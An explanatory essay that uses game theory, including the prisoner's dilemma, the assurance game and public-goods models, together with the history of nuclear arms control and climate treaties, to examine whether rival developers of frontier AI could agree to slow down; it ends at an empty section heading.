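# Prisoner's dilemma, public good or assurance game: what nuclear arms control and climate policy imply for cooperation on frontier AI

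## The games and the goods: what the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a small number of companies build, most of them in the United States and China. The heads of several of these companies accept that people could lose control of such systems, and rushing makes it harder to find the systems' faults before that happens. People disagree about whether rival companies and governments could agree to slow down, and both sides argue from precedent, mainly nuclear arms control and climate treaties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty on AI safety would be unstable because each side would be tempted to break out and seize a decisive lead. He added that climate treaties gave little encouragement, even though he considered climate a much easier problem. A post of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s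 Dilemma*, quotes him and replies that if the risk of losing control is high enough, each side does better to hold back as long as the other does. In game theory, these two positions describe different games, which call for different kinds of agreement.

### Five games

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest models have two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. In the AI case, cooperating means restraint (holding development to a pace judged safe) and defecting means racing (developing as fast as possible at the expense of safety). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual names for the four possible payoffs. The temptation, T, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. The reward, R, goes to each if both cooperate, and the punishment, P, to each if both defect. The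 sucker's payoff, S, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. How the players rank these four payoffs determines which game they are in.

In a prisoner's dilemma the ranking is T > R > P > S. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. Both get a moderate sentence if both confess, and a very short one if both stay silent. Any numbers that keep the ranking show the structure. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

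| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and so does Column, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Trust does not help, because a player who was certain of the other's cooperation would still gain by defecting.

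The assurance game, or stag hunt, reverses one comparison: the reward now exceeds the temptation, so the ranking is R > T ≥ P > S. The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The usual numbers are these:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
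| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter prefers to stay if he expects the other to stay, since 4 beats 3, and to leave if he expects the other to leave, since 3 beats 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first. Here T and P are equal because a hunter's catch of hare does not depend on the other's choice. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms allows that hunting hare might go slightly better without a competitor, which puts T a little above P. He still counts that game as a stag hunt because the tension between risk and mutual benefit remains.

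Three other games matter for the AI debate, and the political scientist Kenneth Oye discusses them alongside the first two in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each would most like the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst outcome for both, so a player who is sure that the other will not swerve should do so. In deadlock, both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so they have nothing to negotiate. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. In harmony, each side prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. Oye mentions economists who believe that a country gains by opening its markets even if no other country does. If all governments believed this, they would not need treaties to establish free trade.

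| Game | Ranking of payoffs | Equilibria in a single play |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect |
| Assurance game | R > T ≥ P > S | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One cooperates and the other defects |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both defect, and both prefer this to mutual cooperation |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Both cooperate |

Watching a race does not settle which game the racers are in, because mutual defection is an equilibrium in three of the five games in the table. To tell those three apart, one has to know what each side would do if it were sure of the other's restraint, and whether it would accept limits on itself in exchange for that restraint. Harrison Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models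 of the international conflicts that scholars explain with them. Oye drew a practical lesson from this, which was to consider whether a conflict is deadlock before asking why two sides with a common interest failed to act on it.

### How much confidence cooperation requires

Both players in an assurance game prefer the cooperative equilibrium, but they can still end up in the one where neither cooperates. This can happen because each must choose without knowing what the other will do, and a player who cooperates alone gets the worst result.

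Let p be the probability that a player assigns to the other's cooperation. Cooperating then yields, on average, pR + (1 − p)S. Defecting yields pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperation is the better choice when the first sum is larger, that is, when p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S). Solving for p gives the required confidence:

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A player who cooperates rather than defects gains R − T if its partner cooperates and loses P − S if its partner does not. In the stag hunt above, R − T is 1 and P − S is 3, so the required confidence is 3/4. A hunter who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other will stay has an expected payoff of 2.8 from the stag and a certain payoff of 3 from the hare, and so should leave, although both hunters would rather have the stag. At 80 percent, the expected payoff from the stag rises to 3.2 and the hunter should stay.

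The formula also implies two ways to make cooperation easier. One is to increase the reward. If the stag were worth 9 to each hunter instead of 4, the required confidence would fall from 3/4 to 1/3. The other is to protect against betrayal. If the stag were still worth 4 but a hunter whose partner deserts got 2 instead of 0, the required confidence would fall to 1/2. When the required confidence is above 1/2, game theorists call mutual defection the risk-dominant equilibrium, because a player who knows nothing about the other and treats both choices as equally likely will defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, no level of confidence is enough. With the numbers in the first table, defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating at every value of p.

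Cooperation in an assurance game requires each side to be confident that the other will cooperate, and too little confidence on either side is enough to prevent it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, show this with a model of the security dilemma, in which states that would prefer peace arm or fight out of fear of each other. A normal player in their model has assurance-game payoffs: 1 for mutual peace, 0 for mutual conflict, g (which is less than 1) for attacking a peaceful opponent, and −l for being peaceful when attacked. But each player may also be a "bad type" who always attacks. If g is 0.5 and l is 1, a normal player needs to be at least two-thirds confident that its opponent will be peaceful before it will keep the peace itself. A normal player who thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance of facing a bad type will therefore attack,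 even if every normal opponent would keep the peace. The opponent can work this out and will attack too, however much it trusts the first player's intentions. Conflict is then the only equilibrium, even if both players are normal and want peace.

In theory, moving in turn makes a large difference to this problem. If one hunter visibly takes up position for the stag, the other's best reply is to join, and the first hunter, foreseeing this, can safely begin. Moving in turn doesn't help in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the second player would take the temptation payoff. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that conflict can return in the assurance game when the second player may mistake a peaceful move for a hostile one. They also note that some writers use "security dilemma" for games of the prisoner's dilemma type, while others, themselves included, reserve it for assurance games. Robert Jervis,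 the political scientist who did most to develop the idea, used the stag hunt to explain when rival states can disarm.

### Public goods and free riding

Economists use "public good" for a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. In the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of a meteor shower. If a town dims its street lamps, everyone nearby sees the sky better, including people who left their own lights on. Those people are free riding, which means enjoying the good without helping to provide it. Within a country, the state can deal with free riders by taxing them. No world government can tax states, so public goods that cross borders depend on voluntary contributions.

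A common laboratory game illustrates this with numbers. Suppose ten players have 10 units each. Each player may keep them or contribute them to a common pot, which the organiser triples and divides equally among all ten, whether they contributed or not. A contribution of 10 becomes 30, but the contributor gets back only 3 of it and so loses 7, whatever the others do. Each player ends with 30 if everybody contributes and 10 if nobody does. A lone free rider among nine contributors ends with 37, and a lone contributor among nine free riders ends with 3. These payoffs have the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma, with ten players instead of two.

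The result depends on how the contributions combine, and in this game they are added together. Economists had traditionally assumed that all public goods work this way, until Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other rules. The level of a summation good is the total of all contributions, that of a weakest-link good is the smallest contribution, and that of a best-shot good is the largest. Cutting greenhouse gases is a summation good, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with an imaginary round island behind a dike, whose lowest stretch determines how safe every islander is. Finding a vaccine is a best-shot good. Once researchers in the United States had worked out how to make polio vaccines, every country could use the knowledge.

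Barrett's *Why cooperate?* similarly divides global public goods into aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. A separate chapter covers "mutual restraint", in which states must agree on what they ought not to do. An agreement to slow AI development would also take this form.

Each rule tends to produce its own game. In a two-country example, each country can contribute, at cost c, to a good worth b to each of them, where b is larger than c. A weakest-link good needs both contributions, so a country that contributes alone loses c, a country that does not contribute gets nothing, and two that contribute get b − c each. R is then b − c, T and P are both 0, and S is −c. That is an assurance game, and the required confidence is c/b, so the smaller the cost is relative to the benefit, the less trust is needed. A best-shot good needs only one contribution, so each country would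 rather the other contributed but would do so itself if it had to, which comes close to chicken. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory's prediction that people would free ride least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot goods, and strongly confirmed it.

"Public good" describes who benefits, while "prisoner's dilemma" and "assurance game" describe how the players rank the outcomes. Calling something a global public good therefore leaves open which game its suppliers are playing. People who argue over whether AI safety is a public good or an assurance game may not actually disagree, since it could be both.

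Disease eradication can be either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. It is a weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country can spread again to all the others. Barrett asks what the last infected country would do once every other country had eliminated the disease. If that country would gain from eliminating it too, the countries are in an assurance game. If it would not, even though all countries would be better off with the disease gone, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Finishing the job was worthwhile for smallpox, because nobody would need vaccinating again after eradication. By the figures Barrett uses, an extra outlay of about $100 million saved the world some $1.35 billion a year. Favourable payoffs were still not quite enough, because some poor countries could not afford their part and needed money from outside.

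Small changes in the payoffs can also turn one game into another. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, study "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still add something. In their first example, one unit from a single country is worth 2 to each side and costs 2 to provide, and full contributions by both are an equilibrium. In the second, they raise the value of the first unit to 3 and make the value of later units fall faster. Full contributions by both are then no longer an equilibrium, and the game becomes chicken, in which one country contributes and the other free-rides.

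Contributions to many goods achieve little until they reach a threshold, and then they achieve a great deal. For example, if a candidate needs 13 votes to win, a supporter should vote only if exactly 12 others will. A threshold can therefore make contributing worthwhile for a player who expects enough others to contribute. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies this reasoning to warming. If catastrophe lay beyond a known temperature, and the world could not stay below it without China and the United States, each of the two would have reason to cut emissions once it was confident that the other countries would do their part.

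This works only if the players know where the threshold is. When they do not, no player can tell whether its contribution will be decisive. In experiments by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, cooperation then usually broke down, as it would in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* combines those results with a further experiment and suggests that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10 and 30 percent of the threshold's value before the fear of crossing it makes people cooperate. The range is rough and comes from groups playing for small sums of money.

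### Repeated play

The games described so far have a single round. States and companies usually deal with each other for years. This makes it possible for them to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who defects can expect retaliation in later rounds.

If the game in the first table is repeated, there is a probability w after every round that the players will meet again. Each player could follow a harsh rule of cooperating until the other defects, then defecting for good. If both keep to it, each gets 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w). A player who breaks it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + w/(1 − w). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when w is 1/2 or more, or in general when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Players who care less about later payoffs than present ones need a higher chance of meeting again. Oye and others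 call the combined weight of later rounds the "shadow of the future".

Milder rules can also work. The best known is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication some twenty-five years later.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Suppose w is 3/4 and each player must choose at the outset between the harsh rule and constant defection. Two followers of the rule can expect 8 each over the whole series, and two constant defectors 4 each. If a follower meets a defector, the defector can expect 6 and the follower 3. These are the payoffs of an assurance game, with a required confidence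 of 1/3. A long enough future therefore turns the problem of temptation into a problem of trust, which is easier to solve.

It does so only under certain conditions. The players must be patient enough, as the threshold for w requires. They must also not know which round will be the last. If both knew that the tenth round was the end, neither would have any reason to cooperate in it, since no retaliation could follow. That leaves nothing to lose in the ninth round, and the reasoning runs back to the first. (People in experiments do not follow it that far, and mostly cooperate until the last few rounds.)

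Each side must also be able to detect a defection quickly. If the other player in the example needs one extra round to notice, the defector collects 3 twice instead of once, and the lowest w that supports cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A single misread move can also lead to permanent conflict in the repeated version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's security dilemma, if the player who made the move does not know that the other misread it.

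Players must also be willing to carry out the retaliation they threaten. In Barrett's example of pollution in the Great Lakes, the United States would lose its reason to keep cleaning up if Canada stopped, so its threat to stop is believable. With a hundred countries the threat is much weaker, because those that stop to punish one free rider also harm themselves and each other. This is a large part of why climate treaties are hard to enforce.

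The condition about the last round may be the hardest to meet in AI. A first-mover prize, meaning what a state or company gains by reaching a decisive capability before its rival, could be so large that the rival never gets a chance to retaliate. The round in which somebody wins would then be the last, which is what Aschenbrenner fears from a sudden breakout.

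## Nuclear arms control as an exchange of security between rivals

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, starts from the observation that states expecting to fight each other can still have interests in common. Both may want to avoid a war that neither intends, to limit the damage if war comes, and to spend less on preparing for it. On this view, a state accepts limits on its own forces because the limits on its rival's forces are worth more to it, and the rival accepts for the same reason, so arms control does not depend on goodwill.

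### The security dilemma

States often frighten each other without meaning to. People can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but a state that tries to make itself safer usually makes others less safe, as Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade.

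The dilemma gets worse when governments do not recognize it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and implied that any nation that felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience. A government that reasons this way takes its rival's alarm as evidence of hostile plans and arms further. But it can be worse to make the opposite mistake and treat an aggressor as a state with limited grievances. British leaders did this in the 1930s when they believed a fair settlement would satisfy Hitler, partly because of their views on how the First World War had started.

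Jervis analysed arms competition between rival states both as a stag hunt, where a state arms only out of fear, and as a prisoner's dilemma, where it would also gain by exploiting a disarmed rival.

### Building the weapons

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a small model of two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. A country that builds them loses 1. If only one country builds them, it can take 2 from the other. If both build them, each loses 1 and neither can take anything.

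| | Column refrains | Column builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Row builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

The temptation is 1, the reward 0, the punishment −1 and the sucker's payoff −2, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on what a monopoly is worth. Suppose a sole builder still inflicts a loss of 2 but gains only 0.5. Jervis gives several reasons why exploitation may bring little gain, including that conquered land can be expensive to garrison and that other states may arm against the conqueror. After subtracting the building cost of 1, the temptation is −0.5. This is less than the reward, so the game becomes an assurance game, with a required confidence of 2/3. If better defences also cut the victim's loss from 2 to 1.2, the required confidence falls to about 29 percent. If they cut the loss below the cost of building, a country does better unarmed even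 when its rival is armed, and the game is harmony.

More generally, let c be the cost of arming, g the gain from being the only one armed, and l the loss from being the only one unarmed. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when both g and l are larger than c, an assurance game when only l is, chicken when only g is, and harmony when neither is. Two countries can therefore move from one game to another even if their feelings toward each other stay the same.

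Much of Jervis's article is about what changes g and l, including the offence–defence balance. The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This raises both g and l, which pushes rivals towards the prisoner's dilemma. When the defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, so each round of arming is smaller than the last.

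The other factor is whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. If they do, a state that only wants to keep what it has can show this by what it buys, and its neighbours get a warning when somebody starts preparing to attack. This mainly affects confidence. In an assurance game, a state that can see its rival building nothing but fortifications has good reason to expect restraint. Jervis combined the two factors into four possible worlds:

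| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case: even states content with what they have must behave like aggressors | The security dilemma operates, but rivals can often settle on levels of arms that both can live with |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed, so states must watch each other closely | The safest case: states can defend themselves without threatening anyone, and aggressors reveal themselves |

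Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the case where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike. He placed Europe before 1914 in the case where they look alike and attack has the advantage, because its leaders believed that it did. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced them that attack would win the next war too, although trenches and machine guns had already given the defence an overwhelming advantage. If they had known this, they could have secured their frontiers without giving anyone a reason to strike first.

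The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is often blurred. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops, though such missiles seem purely defensive because they can be used only once enemy aircraft arrive. Still, states have occasionally based arms agreements on the distinction. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. Japan's fleet was then too small to defeat America's except close to home, and an American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no protected bases from which to attack Japan. Each side gave up some ability to attack in return for security at home, and the exchange held into the 1930s, until Japan wanted more than security.

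No agreement stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, states would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the plan's failure. One explanation is that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent.

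### Using them

Once both sides have the weapons, they face a different decision. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models this decision by assuming that each side could retaliate after an attack, but with fewer weapons, because the first strike would destroy some of them.

| | Column refrains | Column strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **Row strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

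A country that strikes a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and gets −2, so it prefers to refrain if the other will. If the other is going to strike, striking as well reduces its loss from 5 to 4. This is an assurance game, and the formula gives a required confidence of 1/3. A government that thinks its rival will probably strike therefore still does better to refrain, as long as it puts the chance of the rival refraining above 1/3.

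Restraint requires some confidence that war can be avoided, because a leader who is certain that war is coming should strike. Jervis returned to this danger in *War and Misperception*, where leaders who think war is inevitable may see a first strike as their only way to limit the destruction. Real leaders also don't have fixed payoffs. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments, begun in 2019, about an imagined war with Iran that presents a choice like the one Truman faced in 1945. The experiments found no general human approach to using nuclear weapons, and much depended on the context and the person. The matrix can show which changes would make a strike more attractive, but it can't predict what a particular president would do.

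The most important of those changes concern retaliation. If a first strike could not reduce retaliation, neither side would have a reason to strike, even if it feared an attack, and the game would be harmony. If a first strike could destroy most of the other side's missiles, the temptation payoff might rise from −2 to −0.5, and the required confidence would double to 2/3. If that payoff rose above 0, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

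This reverses the usual meaning of offence and defence. A country that can shield its cities from missiles has less to fear from retaliation, so it can attack at less risk. Jervis therefore classed city defences as offensive, along with very accurate warheads. He also included missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, because one such missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. Missiles on submarines were close to purely defensive. They were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were no use for finding the other side's submarines. Either country could build more of them without giving the other a military reason to respond.

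A crisis can add a game of chicken. In a 1971 article, Glenn Snyder associated the prisoner's dilemma with the fear that drives rivals to arm, and chicken with crises in which each side tries to make the other back down. In the Cuban missile crisis, each government wanted the other to give way, and both dreaded war. They also had to avoid a strike launched out of fear. When Khrushchev signalled that he might withdraw the missiles, he also assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis reads this as reassurance that Kennedy had no need to strike first. A reputation for recklessness can help a player win at chicken, but in an assurance game it destroys the confidence that keeps the peace.

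### Stopping the spread

Preventing more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons has a third structure, closer to a public good. Most countries are safer if fewer governments have the bomb, but each is tempted to let others pay for inspections, enforce sanctions and turn down profitable sales of nuclear equipment. The problem also has a weakest-link element, because one careless supplier can undo the others' caution. Between neighbours, it can still be an assurance game if each would prefer to do without the bomb as long as the other does.

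Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The two rivals most able to enforce non-proliferation could thus provide a good that many other states enjoyed.

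### When both sides misread the game

The payoffs in the building game are assumptions. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Scott Plous tried to find out what the rivals actually preferred by surveying US senators and "surrogate" Soviet political elites and reading both countries' political declarations. He concluded that the superpowers might be in a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side likes mutual disarmament best but believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

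This mistake is enough to produce an arms race. Each government expects its rival to arm whatever happens, so it arms to avoid being exploited, then sees the rival's new weapons as proof that it was right. The result looks exactly like a prisoner's dilemma, although both sides would have kept an agreement to disarm if each had trusted the other to keep it. This is the two-sided version of the problem in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where merely suspecting that the other player always attacks can make normal players attack.

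A country that disarms first is exploited in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but in a perceptual dilemma its gesture can correct the other side's mistake. Plous (1987) tested this in an experiment that compared a strategy of matching the other player's moves with one that began with unconditional cooperation and then matched. The opening gestures raised cooperation more in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma.

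The evidence about real leaders is weaker than the experiment. Surrogates can report what they think Soviet leaders wanted, but they may share the misperceptions that the survey was meant to uncover. When Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners were asked about the same two countries, they more often described a prisoner's dilemma than the perceptual dilemma that Plous saw.

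Stated preferences are also weak evidence of actual ones. A senator gives nothing up by telling a researcher that he would like both sides to disarm, and a government that planned to exploit its rival would say the same. Jervis advised states that want cooperation to understate what they would gain by exploiting the other side. If honest and dishonest governments both follow this advice, observers can learn little from what they say.

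Talk can still matter under some conditions. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) describes a model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which two states that are uncertain about each other can exchange messages that require no sacrifice before deciding whether to arm. When states that would arm regardless are very rare, these messages can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero. This is only partly reassuring about the Cold War, because people disagreed about how likely the other side was to arm regardless. Behaviour that does require a sacrifice is better evidence, and a government can make one by letting its rival check what it is doing.

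### Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

Inspection eases the security dilemma when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. It settles immediate worries and gives warning of later threats, although it can't guarantee that a peaceful government will stay peaceful. If these were its only effects, rivals in an assurance game would open their bases to inspection and arms control would be common.

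Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) attributes the rarity of arms control to a conflict between transparency and security. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but whatever it reveals may also help an enemy to attack. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds only ten missiles has also learned where they are. Some weapons can be monitored closely enough to show compliance without making a state too vulnerable. Where that is impossible, the two sides go on arming even if both would prefer an agreement. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the military rivalry of the superpowers, in the arms competition between the great powers after the First World War, and in the efforts to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991.

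Their argument explains failures that might otherwise look like bad faith. A government that refuses inspectors may be hiding a violation, or it may be protecting forces that are safe only while they stay hidden. Even help with nuclear safety raises a related problem. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, one of the works in Hatz's review, found that the more complex technologies required close technical contact, which took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

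How rivals try to reach an agreement also matters. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation as ways out of an arms race. Their success depends on the game and on how well each side can interpret the other's actions. Tacit bargaining is particularly fragile, because when a government cuts its forces as a signal, its rival may not notice the cut or may attribute it to a tight budget. A written treaty can specify what counts as restraint.

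### How reciprocity worked in the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Each government agreed to leave most of its own people exposed to the other's missiles. In the using game, each limited its own temptation to strike in exchange for the other doing the same.

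According to an article in The New York Review of Books, a false alarm about vast Soviet missile defences distorted American strategic policy from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. The reaction followed the logic of the security dilemma. If a rival may soon be able to stop most of a country's missiles, the safe response is to build more. By limiting defences, the treaty weakened one of the main reasons for building missiles. On the day they signed it, the two countries also signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

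A nationwide missile defence needs large radars that take years to build and that satellites can photograph, so neither side had to admit inspectors. The treaty forbade interference with the other side's satellites and deliberate concealment from them. Seeing a radar also revealed much less than learning the position of a submarine at sea. The conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe was therefore mild here, and each side was likely to detect a violation long before it could change the military balance.

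The treaty faced that test in the 1980s. It required new early-warning radars to be built on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, so that they could not easily guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The United States declared it a violation and pressed the matter for years, but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

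Either country could credibly threaten to answer a violation of the treaty by building defences or more missiles because, unlike retaliation in climate policy, this would have protected it as well as punishing the other. With only two parties, it was clear whom to punish, and construction was slow enough that neither could win a decisive advantage before the other responded.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a sceptical American think tank, argues however that hostile political goals drive the armaments of America's rivals, who use arms control to gain advantages over the United States. In its view, Americans have brought ideals to negotiations for a century and come away worse off. If that is right, the rivals were never in an assurance game, and perhaps not even in a prisoner's dilemma. The Krasnoyarsk radar partly supports this view. So does the fact that Soviet leaders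 had reason to fear America's lead in missile defence technology, which would have made the treaty attractive to them even if they cared nothing for mutual security.

But the sceptics' account does not fit the end of the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it valued defences against missiles from smaller states more than the agreement with Russia. By then the two sides were no longer equally strong. Russia had long, exposed borders and could not afford forces like the Soviet Union's, and an article from the Arms Control Association argues that this made it more dependent on formal arms control than the Soviet Union had been. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

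## Climate policy and the free-rider problem

When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia could respond by keeping missiles that it wanted for its own defence. A government has no comparable response to another country's emissions, because if it stops cutting its own, it harms every country, including itself. A climate treaty also has to hold together nearly 200 governments, any of which can refuse to sign or withdraw later. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett therefore studied self-enforcing treaties, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

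### Why only three countries sign

The simplest version of the model, which Barrett set out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and each can either abate (cut its emissions by one unit) or do nothing. A unit of abatement costs the country that makes it 2.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. A country that abates therefore loses 1.5 on its own unit, whatever the others do. Yet if all 100 abate, each ends up with 97.5 (100 in benefits minus 2.5 in costs), compared with 0 if none does.

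Now suppose the countries can sign a treaty. Each government first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to abate, based on what is best for the group, and Barrett assumes they always comply. Outsiders decide for themselves and never abate, since each would lose 1.5 by doing so. If a treaty with m members requires abatement, each member gets m − 2.5 and each outsider gets m.

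| Members | Each member's payoff if members abate | Each outsider's payoff if members abate | What the members choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | Do nothing |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | Do nothing |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | Abate |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | Abate |
| 100 | 97.5 | – | Abate |

A treaty with one or two members achieves nothing, because the members would lose by abating. With three members, each gets 0.5 if all three abate. If one leaves, the other two stop abating and everyone gets 0, so none of the three will leave. No outsider will join, because an outsider already gets 3 and would get only 1.5 as the fourth member.

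Larger treaties unravel for the same reason. A country that leaves a treaty of four raises its payoff from 1.5 to 3, because the remaining three still find it worthwhile to abate. If all 100 countries have signed, a country that leaves saves 2.5 and loses 1, so it ends up with 99 instead of 97.5. The other 99 could threaten to stop abating, but they get 96.5 each if they continue and 0 if they stop, so nobody would believe the threat. The only stable treaty has three members, who gain 0.5 each while the 97 outsiders gain 3 each. The world gains 292.5 in total, which is 3 percent of the 9,750 it would gain if every country abated.

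In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. The ratio here is 2.5, so the stable number is three. The decision to join is a game of chicken, because every country would rather stay out but would sign if the treaty would otherwise fail. If the countries decided one after another, the first 97 would refuse and the last three would sign.

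Under the same rule, if a unit of abatement cost 99.5 instead of 2.5, the stable treaty would include all 100 countries, because it would be worthless if even one stayed out. But each country would gain only 0.5 from it. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can include the whole world only when the world has little to gain from it. A treaty between just two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can always be stable, because either country would end the cooperation by leaving. The difficulty with climate therefore comes more from the number of countries than from the temptation each one faces.

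The limit of three members also holds when countries can choose how much to abate. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) derives it for the case where the cost of abatement rises with the square of the amount. Members of a larger treaty each abate more, since they take more countries' benefits into account. In suitable units, a country that leaves a treaty of m members gains (m − 1)²/2 from abating less. But each of the other m − 1 members then cuts its own abatement by one unit, which costs the country that left m − 1. Staying is at least as good as leaving only if (m − 1)²/2 ≤ m − 1, so the treaty can have at most three members.

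Real treaties are often much larger. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed 37 countries to reduce their emissions, and nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement of 2015. One explanation is that more countries join a treaty when it requires less of them. Under the Paris Agreement, governments choose their own pledges, so they can join without promising large cuts.

A treaty can also be larger if leaving it does more harm to the country that leaves. Harstad and Marco Battaglini studied what happens when countries invest in green technology as well as cutting emissions. A country that already has plenty of clean energy will have to accept a stricter limit in the next negotiation, so governments that expect to renegotiate soon invest less. If one country stays out, the others may still prefer a short treaty, hoping it will join the next one. The lower investment also hurts the country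 that stayed out, which gives it a reason to join. For some combinations of costs, this can support a treaty with many more than three members.

### Why reciprocity fails

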